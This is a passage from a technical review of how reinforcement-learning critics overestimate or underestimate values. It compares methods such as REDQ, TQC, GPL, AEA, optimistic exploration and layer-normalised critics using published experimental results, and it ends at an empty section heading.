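Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), then a leading method for learning from little data. MBPO learns a simulator of the environment, called a dynamics model, and updates the agent on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Both methods used 20 updates per real step. The table gives average scores over five runs, halfway through training and at the end. Training lasted 125,000 steps on Hopper and 300,000 on the other tasks.

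| Task | MBPO, halfway | REDQ, halfway | MBPO, end | REDQ, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,919 | 3,278 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d | 3,308 | 3,544 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant | 4,388 | 4,803 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid | 1,604 | 2,641 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

Averaged over the four tasks, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end. Most of the early lead came from Hopper and Humanoid, and MBPO finished ahead on Ant. With five runs per task, the final scores are best treated as roughly equal, but REDQ needed no simulator and MBPO took about 75% longer to run.

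To explain the result, Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with two simpler agents that also made 20 updates per step. SAC-20 has only two critics and takes their minimum. The other agent averages all ten critics without taking a minimum. REDQ learned much faster than both on all four tasks.

The average bias doesn't explain this, since plain averaging had an average bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on Ant, and SAC-20's was closer on Humanoid. But the bias of both simpler agents varied much more across states and actions. For most of training, REDQ's estimates were slightly too low almost everywhere, by nearly the same amount. This is good evidence that an even bias matters as much as a small one, though the three agents also differ in how noisy their targets are, which could have affected the results.

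Chen and colleagues then varied M and N on Ant. Five critics were enough to stabilise the bias considerably. M = 2 worked best overall, and larger values made the estimates so low that learning suffered. They also tried fractional values of M. For M = 1.5, each update used one critic or two with equal probability. This adjusts pessimism more finely than Kuznetsov and colleagues thought a minimum could, but only on average over many updates.

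Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble, as Maxmin does, failed on Ant with more than three critics because the underestimates accumulated through bootstrapping. Lan and colleagues had tested Maxmin mainly on games with few actions, where it did well. Werge and colleagues later found the same failure with SAC-N, which extends SAC's minimum to the whole ensemble. With ten critics and 20 updates per step, SAC-N scored 1 on Ant, against 4,828 for REDQ. On Humanoid, it nearly matched REDQ, with 5,341 against 5,404.

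Ten critics take a lot of computation to train. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) roughly matched REDQ's scores in less than half the computing time. They used only two critics, with layer normalisation and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

### Dropping the highest predicted returns

Truncated quantile critics (TQC), the method of Kuznetsov and colleagues, adjusts pessimism more finely by having each of five critics output 25 numbers that approximate the quantiles of the return. TQC pools the 125 numbers, discards the highest few and builds the target from the rest. Discarding an average of two per critic removes 10 numbers, or 8%.

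Suppose there are only two critics with four numbers each. Critic 1 predicts 8, 12, 16 and 20, and critic 2 predicts 6, 8, 10 and 12. The average of all eight is 11.5. Discarding one number per critic means removing the two highest in the pool, 20 and 16, which both come from critic 1. This leaves an average of 9.33. If TQC trimmed each critic separately, it would remove 20 and 12, leaving an average of 10. Kuznetsov and colleagues pool the numbers first so that a single critic with very high predictions loses more of them.

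The actor is trained to maximize the average of all 125 numbers. The critics have already learned from truncated targets, so truncating again for the actor would apply the pessimism twice.

In experiments by Kuznetsov and colleagues, TQC scored about 18,100 on HalfCheetah, against 15,100 for TD3 and 12,400 for SAC. On Walker2d it scored about 7,000, against 5,100 for TD3 and 5,800 for SAC. However, the researchers chose the number of discarded predictions separately for each task, from none to five per critic, while TD3 and SAC used the same minimum on every task. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning the pessimism to the task, and some from predicting a distribution.

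Truncation also discards high returns that the agent could really get by chance. If two actions have the same average return, TQC gives the riskier one a lower value. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider this appropriate because high variance in returns tends to inflate estimates, but it also makes the agent prefer safe actions to equally good risky ones.

### The mean minus β times the spread

A more direct way to set the amount of pessimism is to subtract a multiple of the ensemble's spread from its average:

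value = mean − β · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and β can be any number. The target uses the plain average when β is 0, and it is pessimistic when β is positive and optimistic when β is negative. Suppose five critics estimate the next action's value as 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16. The mean is then 11 and σ is 2.83, and the rules give the following values.

| Rule | Value |
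|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 11.0 |
| Mean − 0.5σ | 9.6 |
| Mean − σ | 8.2 |
| Lower of a random pair (REDQ), on average | 9.1 |
| Mean minus half the average gap between pairs | 9.1 |
| Lowest of all five (Maxmin) | 8.0 |

REDQ takes the lowest estimate from M randomly chosen critics, so with M = 2 it is on average as pessimistic as TD3, however many critics it trains. The lowest estimate of the whole ensemble, by contrast, keeps falling as the ensemble grows. For independent normal errors, it averages 0.56 standard deviations below the true value with two critics and 1.54 with ten.

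The formula doesn't specify β, and recent experiments suggest that the best value depends heavily on the task. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) trains an agent with a single critic that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures the randomness in the one-step target, not disagreement between critics. The agent subtracts β times the standard deviation when training both the critic and the actor. The table shows final scores over five runs for some of the nine tasks.

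| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,082 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

The agent scored best on Hopper with the largest β, and on HalfCheetah and LunarLander with β at zero. Özalp found that low scores coincided with overestimation on some tasks and with underestimation on others. With β and the dropout settings chosen for each task, the agent beat a version that used the minimum of two critics on eight of the nine tasks. No single β in the sweep would have beaten that version on more than five. A good part of the advantage therefore came from choosing β for each task.

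A second 2026 method appears less sensitive to its pessimism coefficient. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) take the minimum over the ensemble and also subtract α times the critics' standard deviation. α is fixed, but the penalty grows as the critics disagree more. Over six simulated robot tasks with five runs each, the best setting, α = 0.2, improved on TD3 by 18.5% and on SAC by 18.8% on average. All four values they tried, from 0.1 to 1, gave gains on average. They averaged each run's best score rather than its last, which can overstate the performance of an unstable agent.

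Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, draw the penalty multiplier at random for each estimate, so that the agent is sometimes only slightly pessimistic and keeps exploring. To show the danger of a heavy penalty, they compare a familiar action worth 1 with an unfamiliar one worth 2. The critic overestimates these values by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. They conclude that the agent would prefer the worse action, but the penalised values are 1.0 and 1.6, so it would still choose the better one unless the penalty on that action exceeded 1.1.

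### Adjusting β during training

If the best β varies between tasks, an agent could search for it as it learns. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), a 2021 method, treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options and comes to favour those that have worked well. According to Werge and colleagues, TOP's bandit switches between a few preset values of β. It learns from the agent's performance on recent attempts at the task, so it needs no estimate of the critics' bias. However, it can't choose a value outside the preset list, and a designer must still choose the bandit's settings.

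Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) estimates the bias directly. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) measured the bias of simple variants of SAC and found that it differed between tasks, stages of training and even runs that differed only in random seed. They concluded that no fixed penalty could cancel it. GPL subtracts β times the average gap between pairs of critics. It starts from TD3's value, β = 0.5, and adjusts β alongside the critics.

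GPL adjusts β by comparing two numbers that the agent has already computed for each stored step. The first is the critic's estimate for the stored action. GPL assumes that this estimate is about right on average, because an older version of the actor chose the action and the current actor has not tuned it to the critic's errors. The second is the target, which can be overestimated because it includes the value of an action that the current actor would choose. If the targets in a batch average 11 and the estimates average 10, GPL treats the difference as overestimation and raises β. If the targets are lower than the estimates, it lowers β.

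The assumption is fragile because the critic trains towards those same targets. If the targets stay too high, the critic's estimates rise to match them, the difference between the two disappears, and β stops changing while the bias remains. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias can enter the estimates this way. They argue that β still moves in the right direction because each actor update creates new errors that show up in the targets first. They also found that performance held up when training began with different values of β.

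On five simulated robot tasks with five runs each, SAC with GPL beat REDQ, MBPO and SAC-20 throughout. It reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, about 2.5 times faster than REDQ. A second experiment isolates the penalty's effect better, because Cetin and Celiktutan changed only one part of DrQv2, an agent that learns from camera images, by replacing its clipped minimum with the GPL penalty. This raised the average score over 12 tasks at 1.5 million frames from 545 to 620. The average reached 640 when the actor also used a smaller penalty early in training to encourage exploration.

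Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation (AEA), the method of Werge and colleagues, learns one coefficient for the critics' targets and another for the actor. Each multiplies the average gap between pairs of critics. If most targets in a batch are below the estimates the actor uses, the target coefficient moves a fixed step towards optimism, and otherwise it moves a step towards pessimism. The actor's coefficient moves to bring the actor's estimates closer to the targets. Like GPL, AEA compares the critics with their own targets, so the two can agree without either matching the true return.

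With ten critics, 20 updates per step and 10 runs per task, AEA had a higher average score than REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks. The largest difference was on Hopper-stand, where AEA scored 935 and REDQ scored 109. Most other differences were modest, and REDQ scored higher on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and Cheetah-run. With two critics and one update per step, AEA did about as well as standard methods. The learned coefficients varied widely between tasks and over training. The critics' coefficient usually became pessimistic, while the actor's stayed near neutral or became optimistic, which suggests that using the same amount of pessimism for both is a poor default.

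Werge and colleagues attribute AEA's advantage partly to its use of all ten critics in every target. REDQ's target depends on only two, and the noise in that target doesn't shrink as the ensemble grows. An experiment by Chen and colleagues casts some doubt on this explanation. They replaced REDQ's random pair with the average over all 45 pairs, which uses every critic and removes the noise caused by the random draw. The agent did worse on Ant and Hopper, about the same on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random draw may reduce overfitting early in training or help exploration.

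## What does underestimation cost?

The clipped minimum makes values too low. These underestimates accumulate over time, keep the agent away from experience that would correct them, and can hold learning at a suboptimal policy. Proponents of the clipped minimum accept this bias but argue that it does little harm. The only cost that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names is slower improvement of the actor, which is a fair account when the agent underrates one action it doesn't need.

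### How small underestimates add up

The smaller of two independent errors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averages −0.56. Suppose that every update adds a fresh pair of such errors and that nothing in the agent searches for high estimates. The target then inherits the bias b of the next state's value along with the new −0.56, both discounted. The bias settles where

b = 0.99 × (b − 0.564), which gives b ≈ −56

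An error of about half a unit per step has grown to 56 units. This bias would preserve the ranking of actions only if it were the same for every action. For that, the same number of steps must follow each action, and the critics' estimates must differ equally for all of them. The table gives the bias when either condition fails.

| Later actions before the episode ends | Bias, errors of standard deviation 1 | Bias, errors of standard deviation 2 |
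|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −5.3 | −10.7 |
| 100 | −35.4 | −70.8 |
| Unlimited | −55.9 | −111.7 |

Suppose one action ends the episode immediately with a return of 0, while another leads to 100 further actions and a true return of 20. If the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1, their estimate for the second action is about −15, so the agent ends the episode. Now suppose the agent must choose between two routes that never end, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. The agent takes the first route unless the true return of the second is more than 56 higher.

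A result proved in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu et al., 2021) explains both cases. A biased update settles on the optimal values of an altered problem, in which the bias in each state is added to the reward. In the example, the bias lowers the reward by 0.56 per step where the critics' errors are small, and by 1.13 where they are twice as large.

These figures are close to a worst case. Errors usually shrink with training, and an actor trained to maximize the estimates pushes them up, which cancels part of the bias. TD3's minimum helped most on robots whose episodes end early if they fall, so the penalty for continuing an episode can't be large in every real task.

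The cancellation is incomplete when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the errors again have standard deviation 1. Critic 1 rates the worse action higher 24% of the time, so critic 2's score of the chosen action averages 0.76 instead of 1. Jiang, Xie and Yang (2022) point out in *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* that capping this score can only lower it further. In their method, critic 1 selects only from the K actions that critic 2 rates highest. They proved that the underestimation shrinks as K falls, though a small K brings back some overestimation.

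### Errors that the agent never corrects

An agent discovers that it has overestimated an action by trying it, but it tends to avoid actions it underestimates, so those errors can persist. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1.0 and an unfamiliar one is worth 2.0, and two critics estimate the unfamiliar one as 0.8 and 3.2. Their average is correct, but the minimum is 0.8, so the agent keeps taking the familiar action. It collects no data on the other one, and the critics' estimates stay far apart. The proof that the clipped minimum finds the optimal values in small problems doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

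Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, named this problem pessimistic underexploration. SAC's actor outputs an average action and a spread, which set the range of actions it samples. If the minimum of the two critics has a false peak, the actor moves to the peak and narrows its spread. The actions that would show the peak is false then lie outside the range it samples. SAC's bonus for varied actions stops the spread from collapsing to zero, but doesn't widen it where the critics are wrong.

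To check whether this happens in practice, Ciosek and colleagues plotted the minimum of the two critics and the spread of the actor's actions at six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on Ant. At one of them, the actions were concentrated narrowly around a peak in that minimum. This shows that the problem occurs but gives little idea of how often.

### When the uncertain region is the good one

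In a small decision problem from Lan and colleagues, the agent can quit for a reward of 0 or enter a state with noisy rewards. Overestimation helped when the average noisy reward was positive, and underestimation helped when it was negative. Over 5,000 runs of each method, Maxmin with two to eight critics learned more slowly than Q-learning in the positive case, and its larger ensembles came second to double Q-learning in the negative case. The noise moved each reward by up to 1 from the average, which is +1 or −1 in the main text but +0.1 or −0.1 in a figure caption. The smaller values are more plausible, because with an average of +1 no noisy reward could fall below the 0 for quitting.

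Underestimation did more harm than overestimation in this problem. When the noisy state was bad, overestimation delayed learning, but the agent still found the best policy because it kept visiting that state and learned that it was bad. When the state was good, underestimation stopped double Q-learning from finding the best policy.

Overestimation does not always help when rewards are noisy, however. Lan and colleagues also added noise to the rewards in Mountain Car, where an agent must drive a car up a hill in as few steps as possible. With little noise, Q-learning, double Q-learning and Maxmin did about equally well. With a standard deviation of 50 on a reward that averages −1, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps even after 1,000 episodes of training, and Maxmin was by far the most stable. The noise was the same everywhere, so it gave the agent no reason to explore one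 region over another. In two video games, Pixelcopter and Asterix, the only drawback of larger, more pessimistic Maxmin ensembles was slower early learning, and they finished with higher scores.

Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning*, built a version of the decision problem with continuous actions. A negative action ends the episode with no reward, and any other action leads to a reward that averages +1 or −1, with noise of up to 5 in either direction. They left out the actor and had the agent sample several actions and take the one with the highest estimate, so that any difference would come from the critics' targets. Over 60 runs, the minimum of two critics learned poorly when the reward averaged +1, the maximum learned poorly when it averaged −1, and a single critic fell in between.

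They then ran TD3 on simulated robots with four versions of the target, using the minimum of the two critics, the maximum, the average, or one critic drawn at random for each episode. Each version had 10 runs per task. On Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the minimum gave the highest returns, the maximum gave the lowest, and the other two fell in between. The order was roughly reversed on Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target, and Swimmer, a snake-like robot. Swimmer is also the task where Furuta and colleagues found a clear gain from using a single critic in SAC.

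In the final experiment, the agent used a simple bandit to pick either the minimum or the maximum for the targets before each episode, based on the returns each had produced so far. The table shows the best evaluation from each run, averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with the choice | SAC | SAC with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 97 ± 30 | 145 ± 13 | 83 ± 18 | 145 ± 16 |
| Ant | 4,873 ± 816 | 5,649 ± 269 | 4,826 ± 855 | 4,551 ± 771 |
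| Hopper | 3,230 ± 500 | 3,504 ± 144 | 3,421 ± 104 | 3,484 ± 118 |
| Walker2d | 4,089 ± 978 | 4,231 ± 563 | 4,391 ± 608 | 4,666 ± 394 |
| Humanoid | 5,349 ± 130 | 5,346 ± 106 | 5,424 ± 62 | 5,327 ± 80 |

The choice produced its one large gain on Swimmer, where it raised TD3's score by about half and SAC's by about three quarters. On the other four tasks, the agents ended training with the minimum, and most differences in score were within the spread between runs. The results support the minimum as a default for these walking robots, but show that it can greatly reduce scores on other tasks. They don't show which feature of a task determines whether the minimum works well.

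### Settling on the wrong policy

Ren and colleagues found a cost that doesn't depend on exploration. Their example has two states. In the first, action 0 gives a reward of 1.1 and keeps the agent there, while action 1 gives 1.0 and moves it to the second state, where every action gives 1.0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second state is worth 100, and the first is worth 110 to an agent that always picks action 0. Each update adds a random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate, as in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis.

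A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged on average, so learning can settle there. Double Q-learning has three fixed points for the first state.

| Estimated value of the first state | How often the agent picks action 0 |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110.00 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, the estimates sustain themselves as follows.

1. If the first state is worth 100.16, action 0 is worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and action 1 is worth 100.
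2. A gap of 0.26 is small next to errors of up to 1 on each estimate, so the agent picks the wrong action 38% of the time.
3. The average value of its choices is 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.16, which is the value it started from.

At 110 the gap between the actions is 10, which is too large for errors of this size to obscure. If chance raises the estimate above the middle value, 101.16, learning tends to move it up to 110, and below that it tends to fall back to 100.16. Ren and colleagues proved that each of these values is the true value of a policy that makes mistakes at the stated rate. The estimate is therefore accurate for the agent's current behaviour and too low only for the best behaviour, so comparing it with the returns the agent obtains would reveal no error.

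In 1,000 simulated runs of the problem, with normally distributed errors and all estimates starting at 100, nearly a third had still not found the best policy after 200,000 iterations. The starting estimates were close to the trap, and a trapped agent loses only about 9% of the available value, so the example shows the mechanism but not the typical size of its effect. Clipped double Q-learning also has three fixed points in a slightly modified problem, and at the lowest one it picks the wrong action 17% of the time.

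Ren and colleagues left open whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several fixed points. In their model it can't. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their maxima also differ by at most d, so each discounted update brings the two sets closer together, and there is only one fixed point. But that fixed point is no better here. The maximum inflates the second state's value from 100 to 133 because that state has two equally good actions, and the first state's value settles at about 133.5. The agent again picks action 0 only about 60% of the time. In this problem, some runs escape the poor fixed point that pessimism creates, but without pessimism every run would end up with this error.

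### Discrete SAC and Atari

SAC was designed for continuous actions, and versions for discrete actions have done badly on Atari games. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin et al., 2022) attributes this partly to the clipped minimum. It compares the critics' estimates with the true values over three runs on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The minimum of two critics stayed below the true values, while a single critic overestimated them but the agent scored much better.

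In a test on six games, replacing the minimum with the average of the two critics and limiting how far each update could move an estimate improved on discrete SAC in five. Discrete SAC's policy could also change too abruptly, and adding only a penalty on sudden changes in how varied its actions are helped in all six games. With both changes, the average score over 20 games at 10 million steps rose from 151% to 220% of the human level, and the median rose from 91% to 114%.

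The results for individual games weaken the case against taking the minimum of the critics. The revised agent beat discrete SAC on 14 of the 20 games and tied on one, but it lost on both games that Zhou and colleagues had used to diagnose underestimation. It scored 3,176 on Ms. Pac-Man, against 3,221 for discrete SAC, and 646 on Frostbite, against 4,806. However, a separate plot in the same paper shows the averaged critics far ahead on Frostbite. With three runs per game, chance may account for some of these results. The early advantage of a single critic, measured after 2 million steps on Frostbite and 5 million on Ms. Pac-Man, is still consistent with pessimism slowing early exploration.

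*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) attributes discrete SAC's poor results on Atari mainly to a different cause. SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, appears in both the actor's objective and the critics' targets, and separating the two bonuses improved the results significantly. If this diagnosis is right, underestimation is at most a secondary cause. Zhou and colleagues' own results with the penalty on sudden changes also suggest this.

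### Underestimation in recent agents

*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found underestimation in SAC agents with unusually small actor networks, which are useful when the finished policy has to run on limited hardware. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their average or maximum, in both the critics' targets and the actor's update, raised value estimates and improved the performance of many small actors. In some cases, such as a task where a one-legged robot has to hop, a small actor trained with the new rule beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The change also helped the smallest actor in DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images.

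The higher values themselves may not have caused the gain. The average and the maximum also reduced signs of overfitting in the critics and kept more independent features active in their last layer, but had no notable effect on the same measures in the actor. This suggests that the benefit came through better critics, whether or not underestimation had been the problem.

In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from an agent with two actors and two critics that still underestimated values. One of their variants scores one actor's action with the minimum of the critics and the other's with a single critic, then mixes the two scores with an adjustable weight. Varying the weight moved the bias predictably from underestimation to overestimation, and each direction of bias helped in different environments.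 Their agents also learned richer descriptions of states and actions, and the results agree with the earlier findings of Lan, Turcato and their colleagues.

### Exploring on a higher estimate

An agent needs low value estimates in its targets to stop errors from spreading, but it can use different estimates to choose which actions to try. Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), by Ciosek and colleagues, does this by changing SAC as follows.

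1. The agent computes the average of the two critics' estimates and half the gap between them, σ.
2. It forms an optimistic estimate, the average plus 4.66σ. If the critics estimate 9 and 13, the average is 11, σ is 2 and the optimistic estimate is about 20.
3. At each step, it shifts the actor's average action in the direction that raises the optimistic estimate fastest. A limit on the size of the shift keeps the agent near actions it knows, where that estimate is more reliable.
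4. It takes the resulting action and stores the step in the replay buffer.
5. It trains the critics on the usual clipped target, and trains the actor on a low estimate.

The optimistic estimate never enters a target, so it can influence the critics only through the data the agent collects. The shift also makes exploration more efficient. Without it, SAC samples equally on both sides of its average action, even though recent versions of the actor have usually covered one side already.

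On Humanoid, with four training updates per step, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC 4,586 ± 117, a gain of about 10%. The gain is more convincing because Ciosek and colleagues had tuned OAC's settings on four other tasks. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about the same on Walker2d, and the HalfCheetah results were too noisy to compare. On Hopper, OAC reached the best final score, and its runs were about as stable as SAC's.

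Optimism accounts for only part of OAC's improvement over SAC. When Ciosek and colleagues shifted the actions towards a higher minimum instead of a higher optimistic estimate, performance fell clearly on Humanoid and changed little or not at all elsewhere. OAC's tuned actor was also more pessimistic than SAC's, since it maximised the average minus 3.65σ where SAC uses the average minus σ. The experiments support the claim that an agent can explore optimistically and keep the benefits of low targets. They are weaker evidence that underexploration limited SAC on most tasks, and they leave out Swimmer and Reacher, where Turcato and colleagues found that using the minimum hurt performance the most.

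Other methods separate the two roles by adjusting the actor's objective. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* gives the actor a smaller penalty than the critics at the start of training, then gradually removes the difference. At first, the actor favors actions on which the critics disagree, which yields more informative data but lower reward. In Cetin and Celiktutan's tests on tasks with camera images, the smaller early penalty added little to the gain from learning the penalty. Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the actor and the critics separate settings that can each be pessimistic or optimistic. They warn that an actor with too much optimism takes excessive risks and may converge poorly.

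Better exploration can't remove the trap in Ren and colleagues' two-state problem, because their simulation already updates every action in every state at every iteration. Their remedy changes the target. The agent builds a table from its stored experience, treating states that look identical as one, and computes a cautious value for each entry. The target is then the larger of the usual estimate and the table's value. In the two-state problem, a lower bound of 100.5 on the first state's value was enough for the agent to escape the trap, although the true value is 110.

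On Atari games, adding this floor improved the learning speed and final scores of both Double DQN and a clipped version of it. Clipping alone had hardly improved on Double DQN, but with the floor, the clipped version did better than the unclipped one in most games. Ren and colleagues think this is because clipping limits the spread of errors from the table, where a value that is too high would otherwise raise every target that depends on it.

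## Do current agents still need the minimum?

Taking the minimum of two critics can make values too low, so it is worth using only if an agent has no better way to control overestimation. In 2024, several researchers reported that constraining the critic's network made its values for unfamiliar actions less extreme, and that on many tasks the constrained critics did better without the minimum. Most leading agents of 2025 and 2026 still take the minimum, and recent experimental results conflict on whether they should.

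### Why a critic's values explode

Taking the minimum limits how far the actor can exploit the critic's errors, without addressing their cause. Other research examines why those errors become so large and attributes their size to the network.

The critic's target depends on the actor's next action, which may be unlike anything in the replay buffer, so the critic has to extrapolate. In a typical network, the estimate continues along a straight line beyond the training data, and nothing limits how steep that line is. An inflated estimate raises the target, the critic's weights grow to match it, and larger weights make the next extrapolation steeper. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes how such errors compound across updates and get worse with larger networks and with robots that have more joints.

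Networks trained this way also tend to lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Some units begin to output almost nothing for any input, and the last layer's features become less varied. A critic in this state may fail to correct its errors even when the agent collects the experience that would reveal them.

On this account, the minimum reduces overestimation without fixing its cause. It takes the lower of two extrapolated values, but both may be too high because the two networks train on the same data towards the same targets.

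### How layer normalisation limits the values

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. Suppose a critic's last hidden layer has four features, and the critic computes its value as their weighted sum, with weights 2, 0, 1 and 4. Suppose also that an unfamiliar action produces features ten times as large as a familiar one.

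| Action | Features | Value without normalisation | Normalised features | Value with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 29 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | 4.28 |
| Unfamiliar | 10, 20, 30, 60 | 290 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | 4.28 |

The unfamiliar action looks ten times as valuable without normalisation. Normalisation gives the two actions the same value because it keeps the pattern of the features and discards their size. Training would then adjust the weights until the values matched the returns.

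The limit holds for every possible input. The squares of d normalised features always add up to d, so as a vector they have length √d. A weighted sum can't exceed the length of the features times the length of the weights, which gives

|Q| ≤ √d · ‖w‖

w is the vector of output weights. Adding a constant at the end would shift the limit by that amount. In the example, √4 × 4.58 = 9.17, so every action's value must lie between −9.17 and 9.17. Layer normalisation usually also multiplies each feature by a learned factor and adds a learned offset, which changes the limit but doesn't remove it.

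The limit depends on the weights, which can still grow during training. SimbaV2, the agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), therefore rescales the features to length 1 and does the same to each weight vector after every update. Its critic outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns, and its estimate is the average of those returns, weighted by probability. If the list ran from −5 to 5, no estimate could fall outside that range. SimbaV2 also scales the rewards so that real returns fit within the list's range.

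Limiting values doesn't make them accurate. If the true value in the example were 3, the critic could still overestimate it by 6, and an actor would still favour actions with positive errors. Normalisation helps by shrinking the largest errors, which leaves the actor less error to exploit.

### Sixty-four versions of SAC

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested nine methods from three groups to see whether general methods for training networks control overestimation better than methods designed for that purpose.

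| Problem the methods address | Methods |
|---|---|
| Overestimation | Clipped minimum; TOP and GPL, which adjust pessimism during training |
| Overfitting | Layer normalisation; spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input; weight decay, which shrinks the weights |
| Loss of plasticity | Resets, which periodically restart the networks from random weights; units that also pass on negative signals; an optimiser that seeks solutions where small weight changes matter little |

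Each version of SAC used one method or none from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues ran every design on 14 tasks with 10 random seeds, at both 2 and 16 updates per step of experience, for a total of nearly 18,000 runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies mostly walk, run or hop, and seven from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm handles objects. To measure overestimation, they compared the critics' estimates with the returns from five runs of the current policy.

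Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets all reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. On average, agents also scored higher on both benchmarks without any method from the overestimation group, especially if they used a method from another group. Adding a method from the overestimation group to an agent already regularised by such general methods often lowered its scores significantly. TOP was an exception and did well on the DeepMind tasks. GPL was the least robust method, although it had beaten REDQ in Cetin and Celiktutan's tests.

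On both benchmarks, overestimation was still more strongly correlated with low returns than any other measure, once the two tasks with a simulated dog were excluded. The results therefore suggest that the minimum is often a poor way to reduce overestimation, not that overestimation is harmless.

The best replacement depended on the benchmark. Layer normalisation was the most effective method on the dog tasks, which earlier agents without a learned simulator had failed to solve from joint positions and speeds. Combined with resets at 16 updates per step, it brought SAC close to the best agent with a learned simulator. With that combination, the choice of method against overestimation made little difference. On MetaWorld, layer normalisation did very poorly. Spectral normalisation was among the best methods there at 16 updates per step but did much worse at 2.

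The evidence on the clipped minimum itself is less consistent, because its effect varies both between and within benchmarks. Nauman and colleagues conclude that it helps on the DeepMind locomotion tasks and significantly lowers scores on MetaWorld. But their single-task results show that it also hurt performance on Hopper Hop and Quadruped Run, two of the DeepMind locomotion tasks. Other methods made up for the loss on Quadruped Run but not on Hopper Hop.

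Most of these comparisons appear only as plots, but a smaller test on agents that learn from camera images gives exact scores. With three runs per task and one update per step, layer normalisation raised the score from 75 to 116 on Hopper Hop, but lowered it from 173 to 88 on Acrobot Swingup and from 727 to 680 on Cheetah Run. Nauman and colleagues conclude that their main results don't transfer directly to learning from images.

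### Removing the minimum in BRO

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built an agent on this finding in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. BRO is a version of SAC with a critic of about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. It uses layer normalisation after every layer, weight decay and periodic resets. Its target uses the average of the critics, and it explores with a separate, more optimistic policy. On 40 tasks from three benchmarks, BRO outperformed the leading agents, both those that use a learned simulator and those that don't.

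An ablation then undid BRO's design choices one at a time. The three most damaging changes were restoring the minimum, shrinking the critic to standard size and making only one update per step instead of ten. Removing the optimistic exploration policy lowered performance by about 10%, less than restoring the minimum did. The gains from dropping the minimum and exploring optimistically were largest for smaller critics and early in training, when pessimism can also keep an agent from exploring.

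Dropping the minimum was safe only with the right critic network. The following table compares three critic networks on the dog tasks, all in BRO, which does not use the minimum.

| Critic network | Final return | Average estimated value | Average error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's, with layer normalisation | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| With spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

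No agent can score more than 1,000 on these tasks, so the plain critic's average estimate was over 100 times the highest possible return. The comparison doesn't include a plain critic with the minimum, so it can't show whether clipping would have prevented this overestimation. Moderate value estimates are also not enough for a high return, because the critic with spectral normalisation had much lower estimates than the plain one but earned the lowest return.

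### Critics without layer normalisation

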